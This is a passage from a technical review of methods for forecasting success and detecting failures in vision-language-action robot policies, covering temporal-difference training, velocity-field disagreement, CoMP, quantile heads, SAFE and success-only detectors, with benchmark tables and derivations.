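The success raises the forecast at step 3 first, at step 2 one round later, and at step 1 the round after that. If training used only this attempt, all three forecasts would eventually approach 1. When similar situations also occur in failed attempts, the forecasts settle between 0 and 1.

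The idea had appeared outside robotics shortly before. *Incremental Sequence Classification with Temporal Consistency* (NeurIPS 2025) trained text classifiers to make successive predictions that agree on average, and reported that the classifiers could learn from much less data. One application was checking a language model's answers to school math problems while the model was still writing them.

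### Results on simulated and real robots

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues tested temporal-difference training on four VLAs, using LIBERO-10 and recordings from two real robot arms, a WidowX and a Franka. They trained small networks on most of the tasks and tested them on the rest, using 21 different splits. Some networks received token probabilities (for OpenVLA, the ten highest in each action dimension), while others received the policy's internal features, as in SAFE. All the networks in the table have a memory of earlier steps.

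The table shows sequential Brier scores on unseen tasks, where lower is better. "Outcome" means every step was trained on the final result, and "next step" means temporal-difference training. The constant column gives the score for always forecasting the overall success rate.

| Model and data | Constant | Tokens, outcome | Tokens, next step | Features, outcome | Features, next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
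| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.250 | 0.206 | 0.197 | 0.255 | 0.218 |
| OpenVLA, WidowX | 0.248 | 0.344 | 0.192 | 0.213 | 0.153 |
| UniVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.085 | 0.152 | 0.107 | 0.162 | 0.100 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 0.240 | 0.158 | 0.141 | 0.148 | 0.163 |
| π0-FAST, Franka | 0.250 | 0.243 | 0.228 | 0.288 | 0.215 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.146 | none | none | 0.172 | 0.097 |

Temporal-difference training improved the Brier score in ten of the eleven comparisons. The largest gain came with token probabilities on the WidowX, where the score fell from 0.344 to 0.192. The WidowX results are among the most convincing because every attempt there lasted exactly 50 steps, so a network could not infer the outcome from an attempt's length. On LIBERO, the scores compare attempts at the same fraction of their length, so a network that tracks time may still have an advantage.

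The UniVLA results are a reason for caution about these improvements. UniVLA succeeded in about 91% of attempts, and always forecasting 91% would have given a better Brier score than any of the trained networks did. One possible reason is that the researchers gave the rare failures extra weight in training. This helps a network learn to recognize failure, but it also pushes the forecasts below the true success rate.

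Some of the gain in the table may also come from differences in how the networks were penalized for wrong forecasts and how their settings were chosen. The outcome-trained networks minimized cross-entropy, while temporal-difference training minimized squared error, which is what the Brier score measures. For the networks based on SAFE's features, Francis-Meretzki and colleagues chose the settings of the outcome-trained version for high AUROC and those of their own version for a low Brier score.

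The AUROC results were more mixed. The researchers cut every attempt to the length of the shortest one at the same task, so that knowing when an attempt ended gave no advantage. With token probabilities, temporal-difference training raised the AUROC on unseen tasks in all five cases, from 0.54 to 0.70 for UniVLA but by less than 0.01 for OpenVLA and π0-FAST on LIBERO-10. With internal features, it raised the AUROC in three of six cases and lowered it in the rest. The biggest gain was for π0, from 0.65 to 0.83, although results varied widely with the choice of test tasks. For networks without memory, temporal-difference training lowered the AUROC in all six cases.

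The results with token probabilities may matter most in practice, because customers of a hosted model could use this approach without access to the model's internals, as long as the provider returns the probabilities along with the actions. Averaged without any training, these probabilities predicted task outcomes with an AUROC of 0.48 for OpenVLA on unseen LIBERO-10 tasks. A network trained on how they changed over time reached 0.73, better than any network that used OpenVLA's internal features. Karli and colleagues' INSIGHT also learns from sequences of token uncertainty, but to predict when the robot needs help.

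The forecasts can also be fairly easy to interpret. In one successful attempt, OpenVLA had to put a can of alphabet soup and a can of tomato sauce into a basket. The predicted risk rose around step 140, when the robot got stuck while trying to drop the soup, and fell after it recovered around step 275. It rose again at step 336, as the robot reached for the second can. Other examples are harder to explain. On Francis-Meretzki and colleagues' project page, the risk in a failed WidowX attempt crosses the alarm threshold in the second frame, so early that the network may have been responding to the difficulty of the task rather than to a mistake.

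Collecting enough failed attempts for training remains a bottleneck. Keeping only 30% of the failed LIBERO-10 attempts in the training data lowered the AUROC on unseen tasks from 0.83 to 0.77, and keeping 10% lowered it to 0.59.

A predictor trained in simulation also worked poorly on a real arm. The network trained on OpenVLA's token probabilities in LIBERO had an AUROC of 0.54 on the WidowX, and its Brier score of 0.413 was far worse than that of a constant forecast. Networks trained on other WidowX tasks had an AUROC of 0.73 and a Brier score of 0.192. (The paper attributes these last two figures to LIBERO, but they match its WidowX results.) For now, a developer who moves a VLA to a new robot has to collect labeled attempts on that robot before trusting the forecasts.

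## Epistemic uncertainty in policies that generate continuous actions

Repeated samples from a flow-matching policy such as π0 or SmolVLA can differ because the policy hasn't learned to handle the scene or because it has learned two good grasps. Comparing it with a second policy trained on the same data can help distinguish these cases, but comparing one random action from each isn't enough, because both policies may have learned the same two grasps and sampled different ones.

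It is better to start both policies from the same noise and compare the resulting actions, since identical policies then produce identical actions. This works less well near the noise value where a policy switches from one option to another. Suppose one policy maps noise above 0 to the right-hand grasp, and the other maps noise above 0.1 to it. The policies are almost the same, but they choose opposite grasps when the noise is 0.05.

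Velocity-field disagreement (VFD) avoids most of this problem by comparing the policies at every stage of generation. One policy generates a chunk, and at each stage the second policy computes its own velocity for the same partly generated chunk. If both have learned both grasps, their velocities will mostly be similar once the chunk is heading toward one of them. Römer and colleagues published the method in June 2026 as *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Vision-Language-Action Models*, then revised and retitled the paper in October.

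The table shows how well three scores, computed before the robot moved, ranked ten LIBERO-10 tasks by difficulty. A value of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0 means no relation. X-VLA is another flow-based VLA, and FastWAM is the world-action model mentioned earlier.

| Policy | Spread of one policy's samples | Difference in final actions from the same noise | VFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
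| X-VLA | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| FastWAM | −0.29 | 0.27 | 0.44 |

Comparing policies clearly works better than measuring the spread within a single policy. VFD has a smaller advantage over comparing final actions. The correlations somewhat overstate how well all of the scores work, because three of the ten tasks were in the training data from the start, and a score can correlate well partly because it separates those tasks from new ones.

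### From disagreement to velocities

The earlier entropy formula for epistemic uncertainty, also known as mutual information, has an equivalent form that uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. D(p‖q) is the average of log(p/q) over samples from p, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. For M policies with distributions p₁ to p_M and average p̄,

epistemic uncertainty = (1/M) · Σᵢ D(pᵢ‖p̄)

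The average p̄ is awkward to work with, because no single network generates it. Römer and colleagues therefore replace it with comparisons between pairs of policies. The divergence from an average is never more than the average of the divergences, so

epistemic uncertainty ≤ (1/M²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ D(pᵢ‖pⱼ)

Each term still seems to require likelihoods, which take too long to compute for a flow-matching policy. The paper's main theorem removes them. With A(τ) for the chunk at stage τ, as before, it is

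D(p₁‖p₂) = ∫ τ/(1 − τ) · E‖v₁(A(τ), o) − v₂(A(τ), o)‖² dτ, with τ from 0 to 1

where E is the average over chunks that the first policy is generating.

The proof follows the divergence as generation proceeds. Both policies start from the same noise, so it is zero at τ = 0. It then grows at a rate equal to the average of

(v₁ − v₂) · (∇log p₁ − ∇log p₂)

where the gradients point toward more likely chunks. Flow matching mixes noise and demonstrations in a straight line, which ties each gradient to the velocity:

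∇log p = (τv − A)/(1 − τ)

The difference between the two gradients is therefore τ/(1 − τ) times the difference between the velocities. Substituting this gives the squared difference in the theorem, and the densities drop out.

The factor τ/(1 − τ) is 0 for pure noise, 1 at τ = 0.5 and 9 at τ = 0.9, so disagreement about a nearly finished chunk counts far more than the same disagreement about noise.

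The theorem holds exactly only if each velocity field is the one that flow matching would assign to that policy's own output distribution. A trained network satisfies this condition only approximately, so the score on a real robot would be approximate even without sampling error.

### A check with two bell curves

To test the theorem on a case with a known answer, suppose an action is a single number and two policies output normal distributions with variance 1 and means 0 and d. The KL divergence between these distributions is d²/2.

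At stage τ, a policy with mean μ has produced values with mean τμ and variance τ² + (1 − τ)². Its velocity at a point x is

v(x) = μ + (2τ − 1)(x − τμ) / (τ² + (1 − τ)²)

Subtracting the two velocities cancels x and leaves

v₂ − v₁ = d(1 − τ) / (τ² + (1 − τ)²)

The theorem then gives

∫ d² · τ(1 − τ) / (τ² + (1 − τ)²)² dτ = (d²/2) · [τ² / (τ² + (1 − τ)²)], evaluated from 0 to 1

The bracket is 0 at the start and 1 at the end, so the result is d²/2, as it should be. A robot adds up ten steps instead of computing an integral, but here the sum over τ = 0, 0.1, …, 0.9 is nearly the same, at 0.498d².

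The example also shows that the pairwise bound can be loose. If the means are ten standard deviations apart, d²/2 is 50, but the epistemic uncertainty of two equally weighted policies can never exceed 0.69 nats (1 bit). The score can also depend on the number of steps. If each policy is certain of a different action, the true divergence is infinite, and the ten-step sum is finite only because it stops at τ = 0.9. An operator should therefore use VFD to rank situations, not to measure how much information is missing.

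### What the second policy costs

To compute the full score, Römer and colleagues draw five chunks of noise for each policy. The first policy moves its chunks through ten steps, and at each step both policies compute a velocity for them. The algorithm squares the difference between the two velocities, applies the weight and adds the result to a running total. The policies then swap roles, and the final score is the average of the two totals.

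The second policy has its own complete set of weights. SmolVLA has about 460 million parameters in its vision encoder and language model, and 97 million in its action expert. The researchers make two policies from one pre-trained model by fine-tuning it twice, for 30,000 steps each time. On LIBERO, they also update both policies whenever they collect new demonstrations. Each update takes about half an hour per policy on an RTX 4090.

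On the real robot, SmolVLA needs 170 milliseconds to generate a chunk on an RTX 5090. The second policy must process the images and instruction itself, which takes about 25 milliseconds, and each of its velocity calculations takes about another 14 milliseconds. A monitor can save time by following only the chunks the acting policy generates anyway and by comparing velocities at only a few stages. With four policies, a single comparison at τ = 0.8 detected failures as accurately as the longer calculation.

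Sharing the large vision-language part and varying only the action expert would take even less computation. Römer and colleagues tried this by adding random noise to the weights of one policy. With noise in the action expert alone, the monitor made each prediction only 8% slower, but its balanced accuracy was no higher than 62%. With noise in both parts, it reached 66 to 68%. Much of the useful disagreement therefore seems to come from how the model interprets the scene. But a separately trained second action expert might do better than a randomly perturbed one.

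### Failure detection with two policies

Römer and colleagues then tested whether a high score during an attempt predicts failure. They used three settings: PushT, in which a simulated robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target; LIBERO-Plus, which changes the lighting, camera position and other features of LIBERO tasks; and a real Franka arm with unfamiliar objects in the background.

| Setting | VFD, balanced accuracy | Best other detector in that setting | Failures VFD detected | Successes VFD left unflagged |
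|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 64% | 55% | 38% | 89% |
| LIBERO-Plus | 79% | 75% | 92% | 66% |
| Real robot | 73% | 70% | 60% | 87% |

Averaged over the three settings, VFD has a balanced accuracy of 72%, compared with 64% for the strongest single alternative. The paper reports this difference as a gain of 8 percentage points. Compared with the best alternative in each setting, VFD gains 9, 4 and 3 points. An operator who already knows which conventional detector suits the job would therefore gain less than 8 points on average, but VFD was the only method that did well in all three settings.

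On the real robot, VFD detected failures late, on average after about half of the longest attempt's duration had passed. Two detectors that look for unfamiliar images gave warnings much earlier. They scored higher on a version of accuracy that rewards early warnings, even though they flagged at least half of the successful attempts.

VFD also had trouble with one of the three real tasks, in which the arm pulls a Lego block off a plate, puts it in a drawer and closes the drawer. It detected only 30% of the failures, compared with 86% when the arm placed a bowl on a plate. Römer and colleagues point out that some scenes look simple but involve difficult contact between objects. Two policies can therefore agree completely about how to pull off the block and both fail.

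### Choosing which demonstrations to collect

Epistemic uncertainty is by definition the uncertainty that more data can reduce, so it should also indicate which data to collect. Römer and colleagues use VFD for this in a procedure called SAVE, which needs only the first image of each possible starting position. Choosing what to demonstrate next therefore doesn't require running the robot.

In each round, SAVE computes the score for every available starting position and averages the scores within each task. It then picks tasks at random, with probability proportional to the average score raised to a power. With a power of 2.5, a task with twice the average score of another is 5.7 times as likely to be picked. Within the chosen task, SAVE requests a demonstration from the most uncertain starting position. Always choosing the most uncertain position across all tasks would instead concentrate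 the demonstrations on a few odd scenes. Both policies then train on an equal mix of old and new data so that they don't forget earlier skills.

On LIBERO-10, SmolVLA reached a 67% success rate with 75 new demonstrations when SAVE used VFD as its score. The second-best score, the difference in final actions, gave 64%. Random selection gave 55%, as did choosing the most visually varied scenes. By the researchers' measure, VFD needed 22% fewer demonstrations than the second-best score to reach the same performance, and half as many as random selection. Most of the benefit came from choosing the right tasks, and choosing the starting position added only a little.

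The 22% depends on tuning, because Römer and colleagues report each score with the power that gave it the highest final success rate in the same experiment. With a power of 1, SAVE reached only 59% using VFD but 64% using the difference in final actions. Each result is also an average of only three training runs. PushT provides firmer evidence because it has ten runs. Over the last three rounds, the success rate was 59% with VFD and 54% with the other score, and VFD was ahead in nine of the ten runs.

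On the real arm, SAVE raised the success rate from 39% to 47% across three tasks. Each evaluation consisted of 30 attempts, so a difference of 8 points amounts to two or three attempts. Random selection came second, ahead of the rules based on visual variety and on final actions, which made little progress on some tasks. Random selection is a fairly strong baseline because it spreads the demonstrations over all the tasks.

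Römer and group leader Angela Schoellig have since presented the approach in a TU Munich press release from November, *“Self-reflective” robot recognizes its limitations* (2026). It describes a robot that stops when it is unsure, waits for help and then trains on the situation that made it stop. The release reports that the approach reduces training by up to 20%, a more cautious figure than the paper's comparison with random selection. In the paper's failure-detection tests, the robot kept going after an alarm to let the researchers see how the attempt ended. The tests therefore measure how good the alarms were, but not how many accidents stopping would have prevented.

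### Uncertainty from a single policy

Fine-tuning a second policy is practical for SmolVLA but less so for a model several times its size. Coherent Moment Propagation (CoMP), which Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues at Nvidia and several universities published in November 2026, needs only one trained policy. It estimates which other weights would fit the training data almost as well, then calculates how much the robot's actions would differ under those weights.

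The first step is a Laplace approximation. It treats the trained weights as the peak of a bell curve and derives the curve's width from the training loss. The more a small change to a weight would increase the loss, the more precisely the data determined that weight, and the narrower the curve.

Doing this for billions of weights is impractical, so CoMP does it only for the last layer, which multiplies a list of features by weights to produce a velocity. The precision of a weight (one divided by its variance) depends on how strongly its feature was active in training. Suppose one feature is active for bottles and another for decanters, and training included 99 bottles but no decanters. If each bottle adds 1 to the precision of the first feature's weight, and the usual mild penalty on large weights adds 1 to the precision of both, the precisions are 100 and 1. The velocity then has a variance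 of 0.01 for a bottle and 1 for a decanter.

The example works only because the decanter has its own feature. If earlier layers represent a decanter the same way as a familiar bottle, the last layer cannot detect that the decanter is new. This can easily happen, because training only encourages a network to keep the information it needs to predict velocities.

Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues address this by giving the last layer extra inputs. π0.5 and SmolVLA already compute internal summaries of the image, the instruction and the robot's state. CoMP adds these to the features with weights of zero, so the robot's actions don't change. But the Laplace approximation also assigns probability to other values of those weights, so an unusual image or instruction can raise the uncertainty.

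### Why BayesDiff's variance shrinks

The Laplace approximation estimates the uncertainty of a single predicted velocity, but the policy takes ten or more steps to generate an action chunk. BayesDiff propagates a mean and a variance through these steps, but it treats the weights as if they were drawn independently at each step.

In the simplest case, the velocity is constant but uncertain, with variance v. The chunk moves for one unit of time, so its final position also has variance v. Dividing the movement into T steps should not change this variance. If the velocity is 2 too high, each step is off by 2/T, and the errors add up to 2.

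If the errors at different steps were independent, they would partly cancel. Each would have a variance of v/T², and the sum over T steps would have a variance of

T · v/T² = v/T

With ten steps, BayesDiff's estimate would be a tenth of the true variance, and with 100 steps, a hundredth. Smaller steps make the robot's actions more accurate but BayesDiff's uncertainty estimate worse.

CoMP keeps track of how the error so far relates to the error in the weights. In one dimension, let P be the variance of the partly finished action, S the variance of the weight, and C the covariance between the two. Let a describe how one step changes an existing error, and b how much the step adds for a given error in the weight. The updates are

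new C = a·C + b·S

new P = a²·P + 2ab·C + b²·S

BayesDiff in effect leaves out the middle term of the second line. For the constant velocity, a = 1, b = 1/T and S = v. With four steps, the variances develop as follows:

| After step | Covariance C | Variance with C | Variance without C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | v/4 | v/16 | v/16 |
| 2 | 2v/4 | 4v/16 | 2v/16 |
| 3 | 3v/4 | 9v/16 | 3v/16 |
| 4 | v | v | v/4 |

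For velocities that depend on the chunk, Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues prove that BayesDiff's total variance is at most a constant divided by T, while CoMP's upper limit is the constant itself. An upper limit doesn't guarantee that the estimate is right, so they also checked both methods against 4,000 simulated draws of the weights for a small flow-matching model. With 100 steps, BayesDiff's estimate was 1/46 of the actual variance, while CoMP's was within 1% of it.

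BayesDiff also ranks situations incorrectly by uncertainty, which affects even a monitor that uses only the ranking. A variance that was uniformly too small would not affect such a monitor. On robomimic, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, BayesDiff correctly identified at most 40% of the most and least uncertain scenes, and its ranking changed with the number of steps. CoMP correctly identified 77 to 93%, and its ranking was stable.

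CoMP has two versions, named after the Kalman filters they resemble. CoMP-EKF uses derivatives to calculate how each step changes an error. CoMP-UKF passes a set of slightly different chunks through each step and measures how they spread out. It needs 141 of these chunks for a π0.5 chunk of 70 numbers and 701 for a SmolVLA chunk of 350. CoMP-EKF is even slower because at every step it needs a separate backward pass through the network for each number in the chunk. CoMP-UKF also accounts for curvature in the velocity field, which CoMP-EKF approximates as linear, and it did better in nearly every practical test.

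### Three simulated benchmarks

The robomimic experiments first compared each method's variance estimate with the variance produced by thousands of weight draws on three tasks: lifting a block, moving a can and fitting a nut onto a peg. BayesDiff recovered only 6 to 23% of that variance, while both versions of CoMP came within 0.2% of it. CoMP therefore computes the variance implied by the Laplace approximation very accurately, but this comparison doesn't test whether the approximation captures the policy's epistemic uncertainty.

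CoMP has a much smaller lead in how useful its scores are. On robomimic with shifted starting positions, CoMP-UKF detected failures about as well as the best of the five other single-policy methods. Ensembles of two separately trained policies did better than all the single-policy methods.

On nine tasks from LIBERO-90, a larger set of LIBERO tasks, CoMP-UKF had the best accuracy among the single-policy methods, at 79%, and the earliest warnings. CoMP-EKF did worse. An ensemble with as many weight draws as CoMP-UKF has test chunks was also less accurate, so extra computation doesn't explain CoMP-UKF's lead. But without the extra inputs to the last layer, CoMP-UKF only matched the best of the other methods.

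Tests in RoboLab, a more realistic simulator, show how much those inputs matter. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues gave π0.5 ten tasks with specific, ordinary and vague instructions, and calculated uncertainty from the first image, changing only the wording. Vaguer instructions should raise the score, but with the ordinary last layer, every method's score stayed almost flat. With the extra inputs, the score rose for every method except DECU, which estimates mutual information. Mutual information has an upper limit, and DECU's scores were already at it. VFD's loose bound is an advantage here because its score has no upper limit and can keep rising.

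In earlier tests by Römer and colleagues, two fully trained policies did respond to wording. As the researchers reworded instructions in steps, for example from "put both moka pots on the stove" to "move the two moka pots onto the cooktop", VFD rose and success fell. These experiments used different policies and tasks, but they fit the idea that uncertainty about language is mostly in the earlier layers, which a last-layer method can't examine on its own.

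The last experiment used SmolVLA to choose demonstrations from LIBERO-10, much as SAVE does. Averaged over several budgets, CoMP-UKF raised the success rate by 3.5 percentage points over random selection, slightly more than VFD did with two trained policies. When the other single-policy methods also had the extra inputs, several came within one standard deviation of CoMP-UKF. BayesDiff's shrinking variance hurt its selections in practice. It beat random selection by 2.7 points with ten steps but did 2.9 points worse than random with 50, while CoMP-UKF's gain stayed between 3.3 and 3.7 points.

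Römer and colleagues had been more pessimistic about the Laplace approach. When they drew the second policy from a last-layer approximation instead of training it, VFD ranked tasks much less accurately, and fitting the approximation took five hours for each version of SmolVLA. They used a simpler form that ignores correlations between weights and didn't add the extra inputs, which could explain much of the difference between the two papers.

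A second trained policy is probably still the better choice for monitoring a robot as it works, if training one is practical. CoMP is more convincing for choosing demonstrations, where a few seconds per scene don't matter, but so far it has been tested only in simulation. Both methods require access to the policy's weights, so customers of a hosted model can't use either.

### What a quantile head measures

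Another recent design estimates uncertainty in a single pass, without a second policy or any approximation of the weights. *Quantile Head for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) replaces the flow-matching output with 21 quantiles for each action coordinate, from 2.5% to 97.5%. If the 90% quantile for sideways movement is 3 cm to the right, the model predicts that nine out of ten demonstrators would have moved the gripper no more than 3 cm to the right.

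The network learns the quantiles by minimizing the pinball loss, which weights underestimates and overestimates differently. For the 90% quantile, the loss is 0.9 for each centimeter the prediction is too low and 0.1 for each centimeter it is too high. If the prediction is 3 cm, the loss is 1.8 for a demonstration of 5 cm and 0.2 for one of 1 cm. The average loss is lowest when 90% of the demonstrations fall below the prediction.

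Wang and colleagues designed the head mainly to improve control. The robot normally carries out the median, and learning the other quantiles makes the median more accurate. The policy succeeded in 99.3% of LIBERO attempts, compared with 97.5% when it learned only the median. On two real-robot tasks, its average success rate was 75%, compared with 58.5% for a fine-tuned π0.5.

The distance between the outer quantiles measures aleatoric uncertainty, which here is how much the demonstrators' actions varied in similar situations. It comes from a single set of weights. If half the demonstrators moved 2 cm left and half moved 2 cm right, a perfectly trained head gives a range of 4 cm, and more demonstrations won't narrow it. For an unfamiliar decanter, the head still outputs 21 numbers, but nothing in the training makes them spread out, so they could easily be close together and all wrong.

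A wide predicted range is poor evidence of ignorance, as an experiment by Wang and colleagues shows. They trained several policies on two demonstrations that started from the same image and instruction but went around an obstacle on opposite sides. Both routes work, so the variation in the data reflects a choice between valid routes. The median of the two leads straight ahead, and the robot never succeeded when it used the median. Sampling from the quantiles succeeded in only 6 to 13% of attempts, perhaps because the head predicts each coordinate separately and doesn't capture which movements belong together. Flow matching, which can in principle keep the two routes separate, also failed every time.

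In a LIBERO rollout, the predicted range was narrow during some parts of the transport and wider when the robot grasped or placed an object. This pattern is plausible because demonstrators probably vary more around contact, but Wang and colleagues caution that it "does not establish distributional accuracy". Measuring epistemic uncertainty with the quantiles would require training several heads separately and comparing their predictions, which reintroduces the extra computation of an ensemble.

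## Detecting failure from a model's internal features

To produce each action, a VLA computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called internal features or activations. These encode the scene, the instruction and the planned movement, and a monitor can use them without anyone having to train a second policy. Some monitors are trained on recordings of both successes and failures to recognize features associated with failure. Others are trained only on successful attempts and raise an alarm when the features differ from those in the successful attempts.

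### Learning from successes and failures

The best-known monitor of the first kind is *SAFE* (Gu et al., 2025), which reads features from the network's last layer, just before the policy turns them into token probabilities or velocities. OpenVLA produces one list of features for each action token, and π0 produces one for each action in the chunk at each flow step. SAFE reduces these to a single list, for instance by averaging them or keeping only the last.

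A small network then turns the list into a failure score. In the simpler version, a two-layer network gives each step a value between 0 and 1, and the monitor adds up the values so far. If an attempt scores 0.1 at each of 100 steps and then 0.9 at each of the next 20, while an object is slipping, its total rises from 10 to 28. A smooth attempt that stayed at 0.1 would have reached 12. The other version uses an LSTM, a network with a memory of earlier steps, and outputs a score between 0 and 1.

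SAFE classifies attempts as failures or successes, but its score is not a probability of failure, because Gu and colleagues give the two outcomes equal total weight in training. π0 failed in only 15% of its LIBERO-10 attempts, yet this weighting pushes the score of a monitor with no useful information toward 0.5 rather than 0.15.

Gu and colleagues projected π0-FAST's features onto two dimensions and found that failing attempts at different tasks ended up in the same region, which they call the "failure zone". In one attempt, the features entered it when the robot dropped a pot. The case for expecting one detector to work across many tasks rests on this projection. However, π0-FAST usually failed on LIBERO through unstable actions that carried the arm out of the camera's view, so the shared region may represent that symptom more than failure in general. OpenVLA tended to freeze or shake instead,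 and its failures formed many small clusters. On a real Franka arm, the projection did not clearly separate failures from successes.

### Tests on unseen tasks

For the LIBERO-10 tests, Gu and colleagues trained the detector on seven tasks and held out the other three. They also tested a reproduction of π0 in SimplerEnv, a simulator that imitates real robot setups. On the Franka arm, they tested π0-FAST, with 30 successes and 30 failures at each of 13 tasks. Like Francis-Meretzki and colleagues, they cut the LIBERO attempts at each task to the length of the shortest one.

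The table gives AUROC for the simpler version of SAFE. The nearest-neighbor score uses no trained detector. It is the distance from the current features to the closest stored successes minus the distance to the closest stored failures.

| Policy and tasks | SAFE, seen tasks | SAFE, unseen tasks | Nearest neighbors, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
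| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| π0, SimplerEnv | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| π0-FAST, real Franka | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

In simulation, SAFE averaged 0.78 on unseen tasks and nearest neighbors averaged 0.74, so most of the useful information is already in the features before any network is trained on them. Token probabilities did much worse, averaging at most 0.62 for the two token-based policies. The results also depend heavily on which tasks were held out. For π0 on LIBERO-10, the standard deviation across three splits was 0.12, far more than the average difference between SAFE and nearest neighbors.

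The most discouraging result comes from the real robot, where AUROC was 0.87 on familiar tasks but 0.64 on new ones. An AUROC of 0.87 would be useful to an operator, but 0.64 is not far above chance, and new tasks are the reason for using a generalist policy. Gu and colleagues suggest that the real tasks were more varied, so their failures had less in common.

### Labels and the time of the warning

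SAFE gives every step the label of the whole attempt. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* criticizes this practice because it obscures the few steps where the failure shows. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) describes a more recent detector, VLA-TUG, which is trained on features from before the failure begins. This should teach the detector to recognize early signs of failure, but someone has to mark when each failure began.

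*If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) describes a failure detector that is attached to an unmodified policy and uses data pooled from several task suites. Every camera frame is labeled with the final outcome of the attempt. For π0-FAST, 56% of the frames from failed attempts came from LIBERO-10 (also called LIBERO-Long) and only 7% from the Object suite. Differences in difficulty between the suites could therefore inflate these results too.

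*Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) objects that SAFE and similar studies measure warning time relative to the end of the attempt, when the task may already have been unrecoverable for some time. This is only partly fair to SAFE, because Gu and colleagues also had a person watch the failed attempts and mark when they would have taken over. For π0 and π0-FAST, the alarm often came before that point. On LIBERO, the detector flagged 40% of π0-FAST's failures after the first step. No mistake has happened by then, so these alarms must come from the scene or the task, but they could still help an operator decide whether to start.

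### Mahalanobis distance

Collecting failures takes considerable resources, and *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* adds that the collected examples may not cover the failures that arise in new conditions. Detectors that learn from successes avoid both problems by measuring how unfamiliar the model's internal features are. One standard measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how the features normally vary together.

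To compute it, a developer runs the policy on the training observations, records the features and calculates their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. For new features f, the squared distance is

d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

Suppose two features both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. For values x and y, the formula becomes

d² = (x² + y² − 1.8xy) / 0.19

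The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 4.2 and 80, respectively, because the two features rarely moved in opposite directions in the training data.

In flow-matching policies, the last-layer features also depend on the random noise from which the action chunk starts, so two identical images can produce different features. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) solves this by drawing one noise sample and reusing it for every observation. It reads the features at the first flow step, where any fixed value is equally plausible for every image. At later steps, the partly finished actions depend on the scene, so a fixed value would be implausible in some scenes.

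The method calculates a separate mean and covariance for each action in the chunk, adds a small constant to the diagonal of each covariance matrix to keep inversion numerically stable, and uses the largest distance as the score. This takes one extra pass through the network, which can run alongside normal action generation and is unnecessary if the robot generates its actual actions from the same fixed noise. The method is closely related to the last-layer Laplace approximation behind CoMP, and likewise cannot detect a change that the last layer doesn't represent.

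### Random network distillation

Random network distillation (RND), which researchers first used to make reinforcement-learning agents explore, replaces the mean and covariance with two small networks. The first, called the target, has random weights that never change, so its outputs are meaningless but consistent. The second, the predictor, learns to reproduce the target's outputs on data from successful attempts. During a new attempt, the score is the distance between the two outputs:

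score = ‖predictor(o) − target(o)‖

The predictor was not trained on unfamiliar observations, so its error there is usually large. For example, suppose the target turns a feature x into x², and the predictor can only fit a straight line. If x was evenly spread between 0 and 1 in training, the best line is x − 1/6, and its error is at most 0.17 within that range. At x = 3, the target gives 9 and the predictor gives 2.83, so the error is 6.17.

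Real networks are more flexible than a straight line, and their error is not guaranteed to grow in proportion to the danger. Gu and colleagues tried both measures on unseen tasks and got inconsistent results. With π0-FAST, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.84 and RND 0.82 on LIBERO-10, but 0.54 and 0.46 on the real Franka arm. These versions had the advantage of using failure data, because each score compared a model of successes with a model of failures.

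### Detecting failures without failure data

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, a method with two stages. The first stage reduces each observation, each planned action or both to a single score. If the score needs training, it is trained only on successful attempts. The second stage applies conformal prediction to further successful attempts to set an alarm threshold that varies over the course of the task.

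Xu and colleagues compared nine scores, including RND and their own logpZO. For logpZO, they train a flow-matching model to map between observations from successful demonstrations and random noise. The model then maps each new observation to a point in the noise space. A familiar observation should resemble ordinary noise there, while an unfamiliar one tends to land far from zero, so the score is the point's squared distance from zero. Using this distance avoids the divergence calculation that makes exact likelihoods slow to compute.

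The tested policies were each trained for a single task and were not VLAs. Four tasks were simulated ones from robomimic, some with the camera shifted 10 cm upward partway through. In two real tasks, a pair of Franka arms folded a towel or cleaned up a spill. The best-performing score in each setting had an average balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. These figures are somewhat optimistic because a developer has to choose a score in advance. logpZO was the most consistent, ranking in the top three in 11 of 16 simulated comparisons, followed by RND with 10.

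logpZO was much faster than STAC, the consistency monitor by Agia and colleagues. It took 0.04 seconds per step, compared with 1.45 seconds for STAC, which drew 256 action samples each time.

### Unfamiliar scenes and actual failures

In the spill task, Xu and colleagues gave the robot a green towel, though the training data had only white and gray ones. The robot usually failed. Most detectors did worse in the altered real scenes when their thresholds were set on successes from unaltered scenes, and some flagged nearly every attempt, including the successful ones. Xu and colleagues argue that many of those successes were slow or jerky and perhaps deserved an alarm. Recalibrating with successes from the altered scene improved the results, but an operator would have to know about the green towel beforehand and collect successful attempts with it.

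Gu and colleagues consider it too restrictive to treat every unseen situation as a failure, especially for a generalist policy, which is meant to do new things. A robot can also fail in a familiar scene. *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model* (2026) tested instructions that contained "not" and recorded 95 attempts in which the robot carried out the forbidden action. An entropy score flagged only 21% of them. A detector of unfamiliarity may miss such failures too, because the robot may be moving smoothly among familiar objects.

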